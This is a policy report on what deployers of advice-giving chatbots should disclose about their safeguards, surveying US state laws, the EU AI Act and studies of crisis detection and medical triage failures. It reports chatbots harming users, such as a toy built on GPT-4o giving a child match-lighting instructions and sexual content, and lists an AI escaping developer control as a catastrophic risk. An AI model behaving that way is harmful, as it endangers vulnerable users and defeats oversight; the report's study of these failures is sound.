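# What deployers of advice-giving AI should be required to disclose about their safeguards

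## What advice-giving AI, safeguards and disclosure documents are

Advice-giving AI is any AI system that people consult about their own decisions, such as whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, whether to sign a lease, or whether to tell anyone how bad things have become. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, Ash, but general chatbots have far more users. Saltz and Leibowicz note in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that products like ChatGPT have become the default for many people in crisis, whether or not their makers intended this.

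A safeguard is any part of an advice-giving AI product meant to prevent harmful advice or limit its effects. Outsiders can rarely inspect safeguards directly, so much of what they know comes from what companies publish, voluntarily or because they are required to.

### Developers, deployers and the same model in two products

The developer trains the underlying AI model, and the deployer offers the finished product to users. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. When another company builds a product on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is only the developer. The other company reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets its software send text to the model and receive replies. It adds its own system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and whatever filters, age rules and warnings it wants.

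In November 2025 the Public Interest Research Group, a US consumer organisation, reported that an AI teddy bear from the toymaker FoloToy gave instructions for lighting matches and brought up explicit sexual scenarios unprompted, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI responded by cutting off the toymaker's access, as Futurism reported in *Not Playing Around*. ChatGPT can harmlessly explain to an adult how to strike a match, but the same explanation is dangerous when a toy gives it to a small child. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues more generally that safety depends on who is using a system and for what, so scores from tests of a model alone often fail to predict how a product performs.

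The safeguards themselves may also be missing from one of the products. When reporters tested election answers through APIs in 2024, Anthropic told them that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and the API later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta publishes a safety filter alongside its Llama models, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that companies building on Llama can choose whether to enable such protections. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and alter it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the safety properties of such models do not automatically carry over to modified versions.

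In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the route to a model can matter. They gave models from four companies the same account of a quarrel that ended with the speaker hurt, without saying how badly, and collected 30 responses per company by each route. None of the 120 API responses asked whether the user was safe. In the companies' own apps, between 4 and 22 of the 30 responses asked this by voice, and between 0 and 28 by text. The test covered only one scenario, and most of the companies had different model versions behind the API and the app, so some of the gap may come from the models. Claude comes closest to a fair comparison because the paper's examples name Claude Sonnet 5 on every route. It asked in 0 of 30 responses through the API, 22 by voice and 23 by text. Even then, the inputs differed, because the API could not accept audio and received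 a transcript with measurements of the voice instead.

A good safety score can likewise come from a filter rather than the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 entirely because moderation software blocked the test prompts before either model processed them.

Outsiders often cannot tell which layer failed, though the deployer is much better placed to find out. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated conversations with users in suicidal crisis and had another AI model mark harmful behaviour in the replies. Claude Sonnet 5 produced five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 10% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 17%. The companion apps Replika and Character.AI did so in 77% to 93%. Companion design alone cannot explain the high rates, because the general chatbot Grok 4.3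 scored 83%. Liao and colleagues conclude that they cannot determine from their data whether system prompts, training, product design or other controls caused the failures.

### Safeguards in the order a conversation meets them

The age check comes before the first message and can be just a declaration by the user. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to affirm that they are 18 or over, and flags accounts for review if a user later gives a younger age, according to its *Protecting the well-being of our users*. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes how the company estimates age from signals such as how old the account is and what times of day the user is active. The system automatically places users it classifies as minors in a separate version with stronger protections, whose launch OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A mistake in the age check changes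 which later safeguards apply.

Developers train the model itself to refuse some requests, such as those for methods of self-harm, and to answer with support instead. This training carries over into every product that uses the model, unless someone retrains it. Its effect can weaken in long conversations, however. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar drop in Anthropic's tests from December 2025, responding appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 86% of longer test conversations, which also varied in severity. Anthropic ran these tests without Claude.ai's system prompt, so the results reflect the model more than the product.

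A detector is separate software, usually a small AI model that companies call a classifier, which reads messages for signs of danger. Some detectors read what the user writes. Others read the model's draft reply and can block it. Detectors miss some dangerous messages and flag some harmless ones. Danger that builds up over many messages is especially hard to catch, and OpenAI calls this a difficult, long-term challenge. Detectors can also miss private language. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 20,000 real Ash conversations, reports that one user had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and that the detector did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal or self-harm content that the detector had missed, and in 77 of them the model offered crisis resources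 anyway. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, but the audit's design makes clear that a detector's failure rate is different from the whole product's, a distinction that company statements tend to blur.

The user then sees a referral. ChatGPT directs people to the 988 crisis line in the US and to Samaritans in the UK. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, Claude.ai may show a banner with helplines and a short digital safety plan. In medicine, money and law, the equivalent is advice to see a doctor, a financial adviser or a lawyer. Saltz and Leibowicz caution that ending the conversation and displaying a phone number may not be adequate support by clinical standards. A deployer could truthfully write "we refer users to crisis resources" about a product that does only this, or about one that continues the conversation and helps the user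 make the call.

Disclaimers may appear at any point, often at the start. In its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, Inflection AI promises to tell users in their first chat that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic states in its own protocol that Claude is not a substitute for professional mental health care. A disclaimer does not change the advice, so it protects only users who read it and act differently as a result.

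Human review reaches very few conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI described using it for users who seemed to be planning to harm others. The company later began alerting parents to signs of acute distress in a linked teenager's account, and in May 2026 it extended such alerts to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the adult alerts cover only users who enrol by naming a friend or relative in advance. If an automated system flags a serious concern, trained staff read the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. The friend or relative gets a brief alert only if the staff agree, and the alert includes none of the chat.

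Monitoring after release covers everything the deployer learns from actual use. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company updates its detectors based on how people use its models and accepts reports of safety problems from users and outside researchers. A deployer can also sample real conversations and have clinicians read them, as in the Ash audit.

### Five documents that describe risk to outsiders

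AI companies publish two kinds of document about their systems' limits and tests. Medicine has three older kinds that do comparable work.

A model card is a short document describing one AI model. It usually covers intended uses, foreseeable misuses, test results, the data behind them, and caveats, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily, most of them citing a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues.

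A system card is longer than a model card and describes a model as released, along with its safety tests and safeguards. It is meant to cover how the parts work together in use, since an accurate model card can still omit the product around the model.

A drug label is the official prescribing information for a medicine. In the US it follows a fixed order, with sections for approved uses, dosage, who should not take the drug, warnings and side effects. Some medicines also come with a plain-language guide for patients.

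A trial registry entry records a clinical trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Before the trial starts, the organisation running it states what it will test, on how many people, and which outcome will count as the main result. It posts the results later, so anyone can compare them with the plan.

A device summary describes the safety and effectiveness evidence used to approve a medical device, including who took part in the studies and how often the device failed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes one for each device that passes its most demanding review.

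The documents differ most in who checks them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who mainly reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | Usually nobody outside the company | Engineers and deployers choosing a model |
| System card | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Researchers, journalists, regulators |
| Drug label | The manufacturer | The FDA, which approves the wording | Doctors and pharmacists |
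| Trial registry entry | The organisation running the trial | Registry staff, for completeness and obvious errors | Researchers, journal editors, patients seeking a trial |
| Device summary | The manufacturer drafts it and the FDA finalises it | The FDA, which has reviewed the evidence | Doctors, hospital buyers, researchers |

### Three readers with different decisions

A disclosure about safeguards has three kinds of reader. Users have to decide whether to rely on the product for a particular question, often within seconds and sometimes in distress. Outside researchers have to decide what to test and whether a company's claim is accurate, so they need to know exactly which product the company tested and how. Regulators, and buyers such as hospitals or schools, have to decide whether to permit the product, buy it or demand changes.

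A parent needed to know whether to leave a child alone with the teddy bear. The consumer group's researchers would have wanted the name of the model and a list of the filters around it. A shop deciding whether to stock the toy needed evidence that someone had tested it in conversations with children. One document is unlikely to serve all three. NTIA recommends disclosing at several levels of detail and accepts that some sensitive information might go only to government or other trusted groups.

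### Error rates and an example chatbot

The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that a safeguard fails to catch. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly treats as dangerous. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are dangerous cases.

The example chatbot is an invented wellbeing and health assistant, used here to illustrate these terms. Its deployer licenses the model from a separate developer. The chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 1%, or 10,000, show signs of suicidal risk. A detector reads users' messages and flags those that show such signs. When a message is flagged, the chatbot displays a banner with a helpline.

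The 1% is realistic for a product of this type. Stamatis and colleagues report that clinicians who read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations found suicidal or self-harm content in six, which is compatible with a true share of about 0.4% to 2.2%. For a general chatbot, 1% would probably be too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Those figures count users and messages, while the Ash figure counts conversations, so converting between them would require knowing how much each person writes.

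## What deployers must disclose today

As of December 2026, chatbot laws most often require deployers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Many also require a protocol for users in crisis, and some require the deployer to publish it. Hardly any require deployers to report how often their safeguards fail. Colorado has come closest, with draft rules that it had not finalised by late October.

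Most of these laws come from US states. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that no federal law governed AI systems or the companies developing them, although older laws on consumer protection and medical devices still apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026.

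Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Most cover only chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations, but the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation.

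California and Colorado place the duties on the "operator", which California defines as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state, meaning the deployer. If the California law covered FoloToy's teddy bear, FoloToy, not OpenAI, would have to make the disclosures.

### That the user is talking to an AI

All twelve laws require this notice, but on different conditions. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025), a deployer must give the general notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Users the deployer knows are minors must get the notice in every case, with a reminder at least every three hours. The deployer must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Tobey and colleagues note that Washington's law goes further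 by requiring deployers to stop the chatbot from claiming to anyone that it is human.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, is the most specific about the form of the notice. Deployers would have to show minors a notice that stays on screen throughout the conversation, in type at least as large as the largest text in the interface. Adults would see one at the start of their first conversation each day and every three hours after that, unless the deployer kept it on screen permanently. The chatbot would also have to answer truthfully whenever an adult asked.

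A person who asks ChatGPT about chest pain presumably already knows that the replies come from an AI and not a doctor. A notice saying so matters more in a companion app where a character has a name, a face and a backstory. The notice doesn't help users of either product guess whether the safeguards will work.

### What the crisis protocol contains

All twelve laws also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Under most of them, a deployer may not offer the chatbot in the state without one. Several states extend the protocol to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a further step for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires deployers to base that step on clinical best practice.

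Only some of the laws require deployers both to have a protocol and to publish it. California's SB 243 does, requiring the deployer to put "details on the protocol" on its website, but it doesn't define how much detail is enough. A page stating that the chatbot refers users at risk to a hotline might comply, even if it left out what triggers the referral.

Colorado's draft lists what a fuller description could include:

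- the thresholds at which a person reviews the conversation
- how the system tells real risk from figurative language
- how it handles risk that builds up over many conversations
- any circumstances in which the system detects risk but offers no crisis resource and involves no human

The last item is unusually useful because the deployer would have to name a known gap in its own safeguard. But the draft offers the list only as examples of what a description "could include". The description goes to the state Attorney General, and the draft does not require anyone to publish it.

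### What risks the deployer assessed

California's second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), is the main state law on what deployers must disclose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The chaptered text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires a deployer that allows child users to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the method. If the deployer used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests.

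The covered harms include foreseeable physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A deployer would therefore have to consider bad financial advice to a sixteen-year-old, but it has no such duty for the same advice to an adult.

The deployer has to document the risk assessment but can keep it private. It has to publish only a child safety policy, which is a "high-level description" of how it prevents the covered harms and meets the law's other requirements. A deployer that bars children has to publish only an explanation of how its age checks work.

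The first independent audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and audits then follow every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor's report must document the deployer's tests of its protective measures. The Attorney General receives a summary of the report and can demand the full report for cause, while the public gets only a high-level summary on the deployer's website.

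The changeover between the two California laws appears to leave a six-month gap. On a plain reading, Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until July 1, 2027. In between, California would not require the three-hour reminder for minors or the measures against sexually explicit content. Deployers must still publish a crisis protocol throughout.

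Connecticut law forbids deployers from offering a companion chatbot to minors if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. A careful company would test for these interactions before release, but the law does not require it to disclose the results.

### How well the safeguards perform

From July 1, 2027, SB 243 requires deployers to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from the reports online. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the deployer issued in the previous calendar year and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The report does not include the number of conversations, so nobody can turn the referral count into a rate. Under the statute, the report "shall include only" the listed items, which seems to prevent a deployer from adding its miss rate to the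 report.

Colorado's legislature gave its Attorney General more room to add disclosure requirements. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's Chatbot Safety Act on May 29, 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the annual report must include any further metrics the Attorney General considers necessary to judge the "efficacy and reliability" of the safeguards. Under this power, the August draft would require the total number of conversations and the referral accuracy alongside the number of referrals. Referral accuracy is the share of referrals that went to users who actually showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

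Referral accuracy is a real measurement, but it can improve while the safeguard gets worse. The example chatbot from the previous section has 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 10,000 show signs of suicidal risk. Two possible settings of its detector would produce these figures:

| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals per month | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Correct referrals | 8,000 | 3,800 |
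| Referral accuracy (Colorado's draft) | 67% | 95% |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 2,000 | 6,200 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 62% |

The cautious setting looks much better on Colorado's figure but fails three times as many people. California's count would fall from 144,000 referrals a year to 48,000, which a reader could easily mistake for a fall in the number of users at risk.

Colorado's draft addresses the miss rate indirectly. The deployer must describe how it identifies and measures failures, including failures to detect someone who needed help, and must report the metrics it uses and their values over time. Each deployer chooses its own metrics, so two companies could report figures that aren't comparable. The Attorney General could demand the underlying records, and the company would have 30 days to produce them.

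For the age check, the draft requires the deployer to report how many users it first took for adults and later found to be minors, and the reverse. This count includes only errors the deployer discovered, so a company that never rechecks its estimates would report very few.

The August text also appears to contain a mistake, because the first report is due by July 1, 2027, but must cover all of 2027.

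These details may change. The state circulated an interim draft on October 6. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before the January 1 start date, and asked for at least twelve months between publication and that date. The state had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, which is a fair point because the rules require so much new measurement.

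Oregon may also produce some evidence. Lines for Life, a suicide prevention nonprofit in Portland, writes in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that one of the law's requirements will let the state measure the safeguards' real-world impact over time.

### Mental health chatbots

Tobey and colleagues count at least eight states with separate laws on chatbots that offer, or appear to offer, mental health support: Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. These laws mainly restrict what a company may claim. For instance, a deployer may not present its chatbot as a licensed therapist.

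Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI before a person first uses them, again after a break of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. A company accused of practising therapy without a licence can defend itself by showing that it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state's consumer protection division and followed it. The policy must state the chatbot's intended purposes and limits, and explain how the company tests the chatbot and responds when a user may be at risk of harm.

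Unlike a bare duty to publish "details", this gives a company a reason to write things down. But filing is voluntary, the policy goes to an agency, not to users, and it describes the testing but doesn't have to include an error rate.

### Why the frontier laws leave out bad advice

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of that risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois has a law on frontier models that also focuses on catastrophic risk.

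SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as the model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The definition therefore excludes dangerous advice that a chatbot gives in separate conversations, even if it harms hundreds of people.

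The bill's origins explain much of this. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, presents the bill as turning leading developers' voluntary commitments into law. It cites an expert report, commissioned by the governor, that warned of weapons and loss of control. Politics is another reason. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes a Google proposal that would make a new regulator responsible for the exceptional dangers of frontier models and leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. Under that division, consumer protection law and the courts would deal with bad medical or financial advice.

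The frontier laws also regulate developers, not deployers, so a parent could have read a perfect SB 53 report on GPT-4o and learned nothing about the teddy bear that used the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "deployer" differently from this report. It calls the company that puts an AI product on the market under its own name the "provider", and reserves "deployer" for an organisation that uses the product in its work, such as a hospital. The company behind a health chatbot would normally be a provider.

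Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The notice, like the American ones, contains no information about safeguards.

Article 13 requires much more, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it or create a danger. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. No US chatbot statute requires as much. But the instructions go to the organisation using the system, and few advice chatbots are high-risk. The category includes software that scores people's creditworthiness and medical devices that need outside approval, but not a general chatbot that a tenant asks about a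 lease.

Stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by August 2026, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the first deadline to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028. Anyone relying on these dates should check them in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which underlie most chatbots, and has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The US companion chatbot laws have no real counterpart to this duty, which would matter for the example chatbot because its deployer licenses its model from someone else. Regulators can ask developers for more information, but the public receives only a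 summary of the training data.

### Software that advises clinicians

American law requires more disclosure to doctors than to patients. Since 2016 a federal statute has excluded some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. FDA guidance recommends that such software explain its logic and data and summarise the clinical evidence. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients. A general chatbot may still avoid device regulation, because the FDA looks at the maker's intended use, and the maker can disclaim any medical purpose.

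The most demanding disclosure requirement applies to certified electronic health record systems. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 covers predictive tools supplied by the makers of these systems, such as a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Clinicians must be able to look up 31 "source attributes" for each tool, which in effect form a compulsory model card. They include the intended use, uses the developer warns against, the training data, measures of accuracy and fairness, and the update schedule. The developer can mark some entries as unavailable.

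In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package called HTI-5. The requirement stays in force unless a final rule removes it, so its value as a precedent depends on whether that has happened.

### Products that the definitions leave out

California's disclosure duty covers only companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations or productivity, bots confined to a video game, and simple voice assistants. A chatbot that answers tax questions and keeps no memory of the user is not covered, even if its advice is bad. FoloToy's bear probably would not qualify for the voice assistant exclusion, which does not apply to devices likely to elicit an emotional response.

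Whether these laws cover the big general chatbots depends on each state's wording. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that California's test depends on what a system can do, not what its maker designed it for, and therefore predicts that the law will reach some general-purpose products. ChatGPT seems to fit California's definition because it remembers users and can keep a lonely person company, but a company could contest this until a court or regulator settles it. NPR reports that some of the state laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots.

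The tech industry helped shape these exemptions. NPR found that it had heavy input into many of the state bills, and describes Google's role in drafting them. Most of the bills follow SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* highlights how a group of similar bills define a minor. Hawaii's applied the extra duties only when the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor, and Arizona's applied them only to minors who held an account. Some safety advocates object that a company could then ignore strong signs that a user is fourteen, particularly when the user has no account.

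Colorado's draft limits a common exemption for chatbots restricted to a "narrow and discrete topic." A chatbot would qualify if it performs a bounded task, such as reporting on an order or booking an appointment. Menu-driven bots could also qualify, but only if they cannot hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm.

### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would add requirements for chatbots used by children. The GUARD Act, led by Senator Josh Hawley, was due for a committee vote at the end of April, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). As introduced, it would require chatbots to state regularly that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require "family accounts" through which parents control their children's use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps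 up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

| Law | Who is covered | Who receives the disclosure | Measured performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve state companion chatbot laws (common core) | Deployers of companion or conversational chatbots | Users, and in some states the public | No |
| California SB 243, annual report from July 2027 | Deployers of companion chatbots | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | Number of referrals only |
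| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law), mostly from July 2027 | Mainly deployers that admit children | Public (policy, audit summary) and Attorney General | Auditors see test records; no published figure required |
| Colorado draft rules, planned for January 2027 | Deployers of conversational AI open to the public | Users (AI notice) and Attorney General (annual report) | Yes: referral accuracy, age-check errors and metrics the deployer chooses |
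| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Users, and a state agency if the supplier files a policy | No |
| California SB 53 and the New York and Illinois frontier laws | Developers of the most powerful models | Public and state authorities | For catastrophic risks, not for advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies offering chatbots | Users | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Companies offering high-risk systems | Organisations using the system | Yes: accuracy and its metrics |
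| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Regulators and companies building on the model; the public gets a training-data summary | None that the public sees |
| US health IT rule on source attributes | Makers of certified health record systems | Clinicians | Yes, unless a final rule removes it |

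## Choosing disclosures that predict failures in use

The laws in the previous section mostly let deployers decide which tests to run and describe. A rule that requires test results has to specify which kind, and one way to choose is to work backwards from failures discovered after release. A disclosure passes the "prediction test" if someone reading it before the product's release could have named the failure and estimated its frequency to the right order of magnitude. The order of magnitude matters because a regulator would treat a failure in one conversation out of ten very differently from a failure in one out of ten thousand.

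California's referral count fails on both parts. A reader who knew that the example chatbot had issued 48,000 referrals in a year could not tell what kind of users the chatbot overlooked or how many there were.

A deployer could publish five kinds of result that might help predict failures in use: scores on knowledge benchmarks, replies to single scripted prompts, replies in long scripted conversations, trials with real people, and audits of real conversations. Benchmark scores are the cheapest to produce but the least predictive of these failures.

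### Knowledge benchmarks and trials with real people

A knowledge benchmark is a set of exam questions with fixed answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who ask it for advice.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios,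 and each group produced 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

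The transcripts show two reasons the models' knowledge did not reach users. First, people left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only partial information. Second, people struggled to pick the right suggestion, because the models offered 2.2 conditions on average and only about a third of them were correct. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

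Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted this failure. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's scores with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. A reader could not have identified the failure, or how often it would occur, from the benchmark scores.

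Simulated users were little better as a predictor of how real people would do. When the researchers reran the experiment with an AI model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Across scenarios, the researchers found no relationship between how well simulated patients and real people named conditions, and only a weak one for choosing an action. This is a problem for the many safety tests that rely on simulated users.

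The trial has two important limits. The participants were acting out a scenario, and a person with a real headache may describe it better or worse. The models are also old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and no repeat with newer models appears to have come out by early December 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The 34.5% success rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. Testing a model alone can probably still miss failures that involve the user, but only a new trial would show how much a model's results alone now differ from its results with users.

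### Single scripted prompts

The simplest test of a safeguard is to send the product one message and grade the reply. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that gives health guidance. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged how urgently patients needed care. The researchers wrote 60 short cases and varied each in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. Each prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

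In 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This figure attracted a lot of attention, but it rests on only four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

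OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The first objection has some support from Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the original cases through six models and changed the format of the question and answer. On the four emergency cases, the share of responses that fell short of "emergency department now" was:

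| Format | Share scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 50% |
| Same patient-style message, answer as a letter | 21% |

All the free-text answers marked as errors recommended that the patient be seen the same day, which the AI markers had to classify as "24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, three-fifths of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient should check first, such as a blood glucose reading. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original researchers' view that the asthma case could only be an emergency.

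The reply by Fraile Navarro and colleagues also has weaknesses. They accessed the models through APIs and never tested ChatGPT Health, so their figures cannot show how that product would have answered in free text. In an earlier version of their paper, they argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they accept in the revised version that this does not hold in general. They do establish that a deployer could move its published error rate from 17% to 50%, or back, by changing the answer format.

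The choice of cases matters just as much. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested respiratory questions and found advice that was not urgent enough in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. These studies used different versions of ChatGPT, so part of the spread from 0% to 52% may reflect real differences between products. But a company could still easily get a low figure by testing textbook strokes.

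Results from single prompts can still pass the first half of the prediction test. Someone who had read the asthma results before launch would have known that ChatGPT Health might tell a person with worsening asthma to wait a day.

The results on crisis banners are more striking, and the dispute about letters and free text doesn't affect them, because a banner either appears or doesn't. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The banner with a crisis line appeared for only four cases, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the basic version, but in none of the 16 after the researchers added normal blood test results. Few people would guess that normal blood results could stop a crisis banner from appearing. OpenAI could have found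 the problem before launch with a few dozen prompts, and one sentence in a disclosure would have been enough to warn outsiders.

### Scripted long conversations

Some failures only develop over many messages. Testers look for them by having clinicians write long role plays, or by having an AI model play a user with a particular problem.

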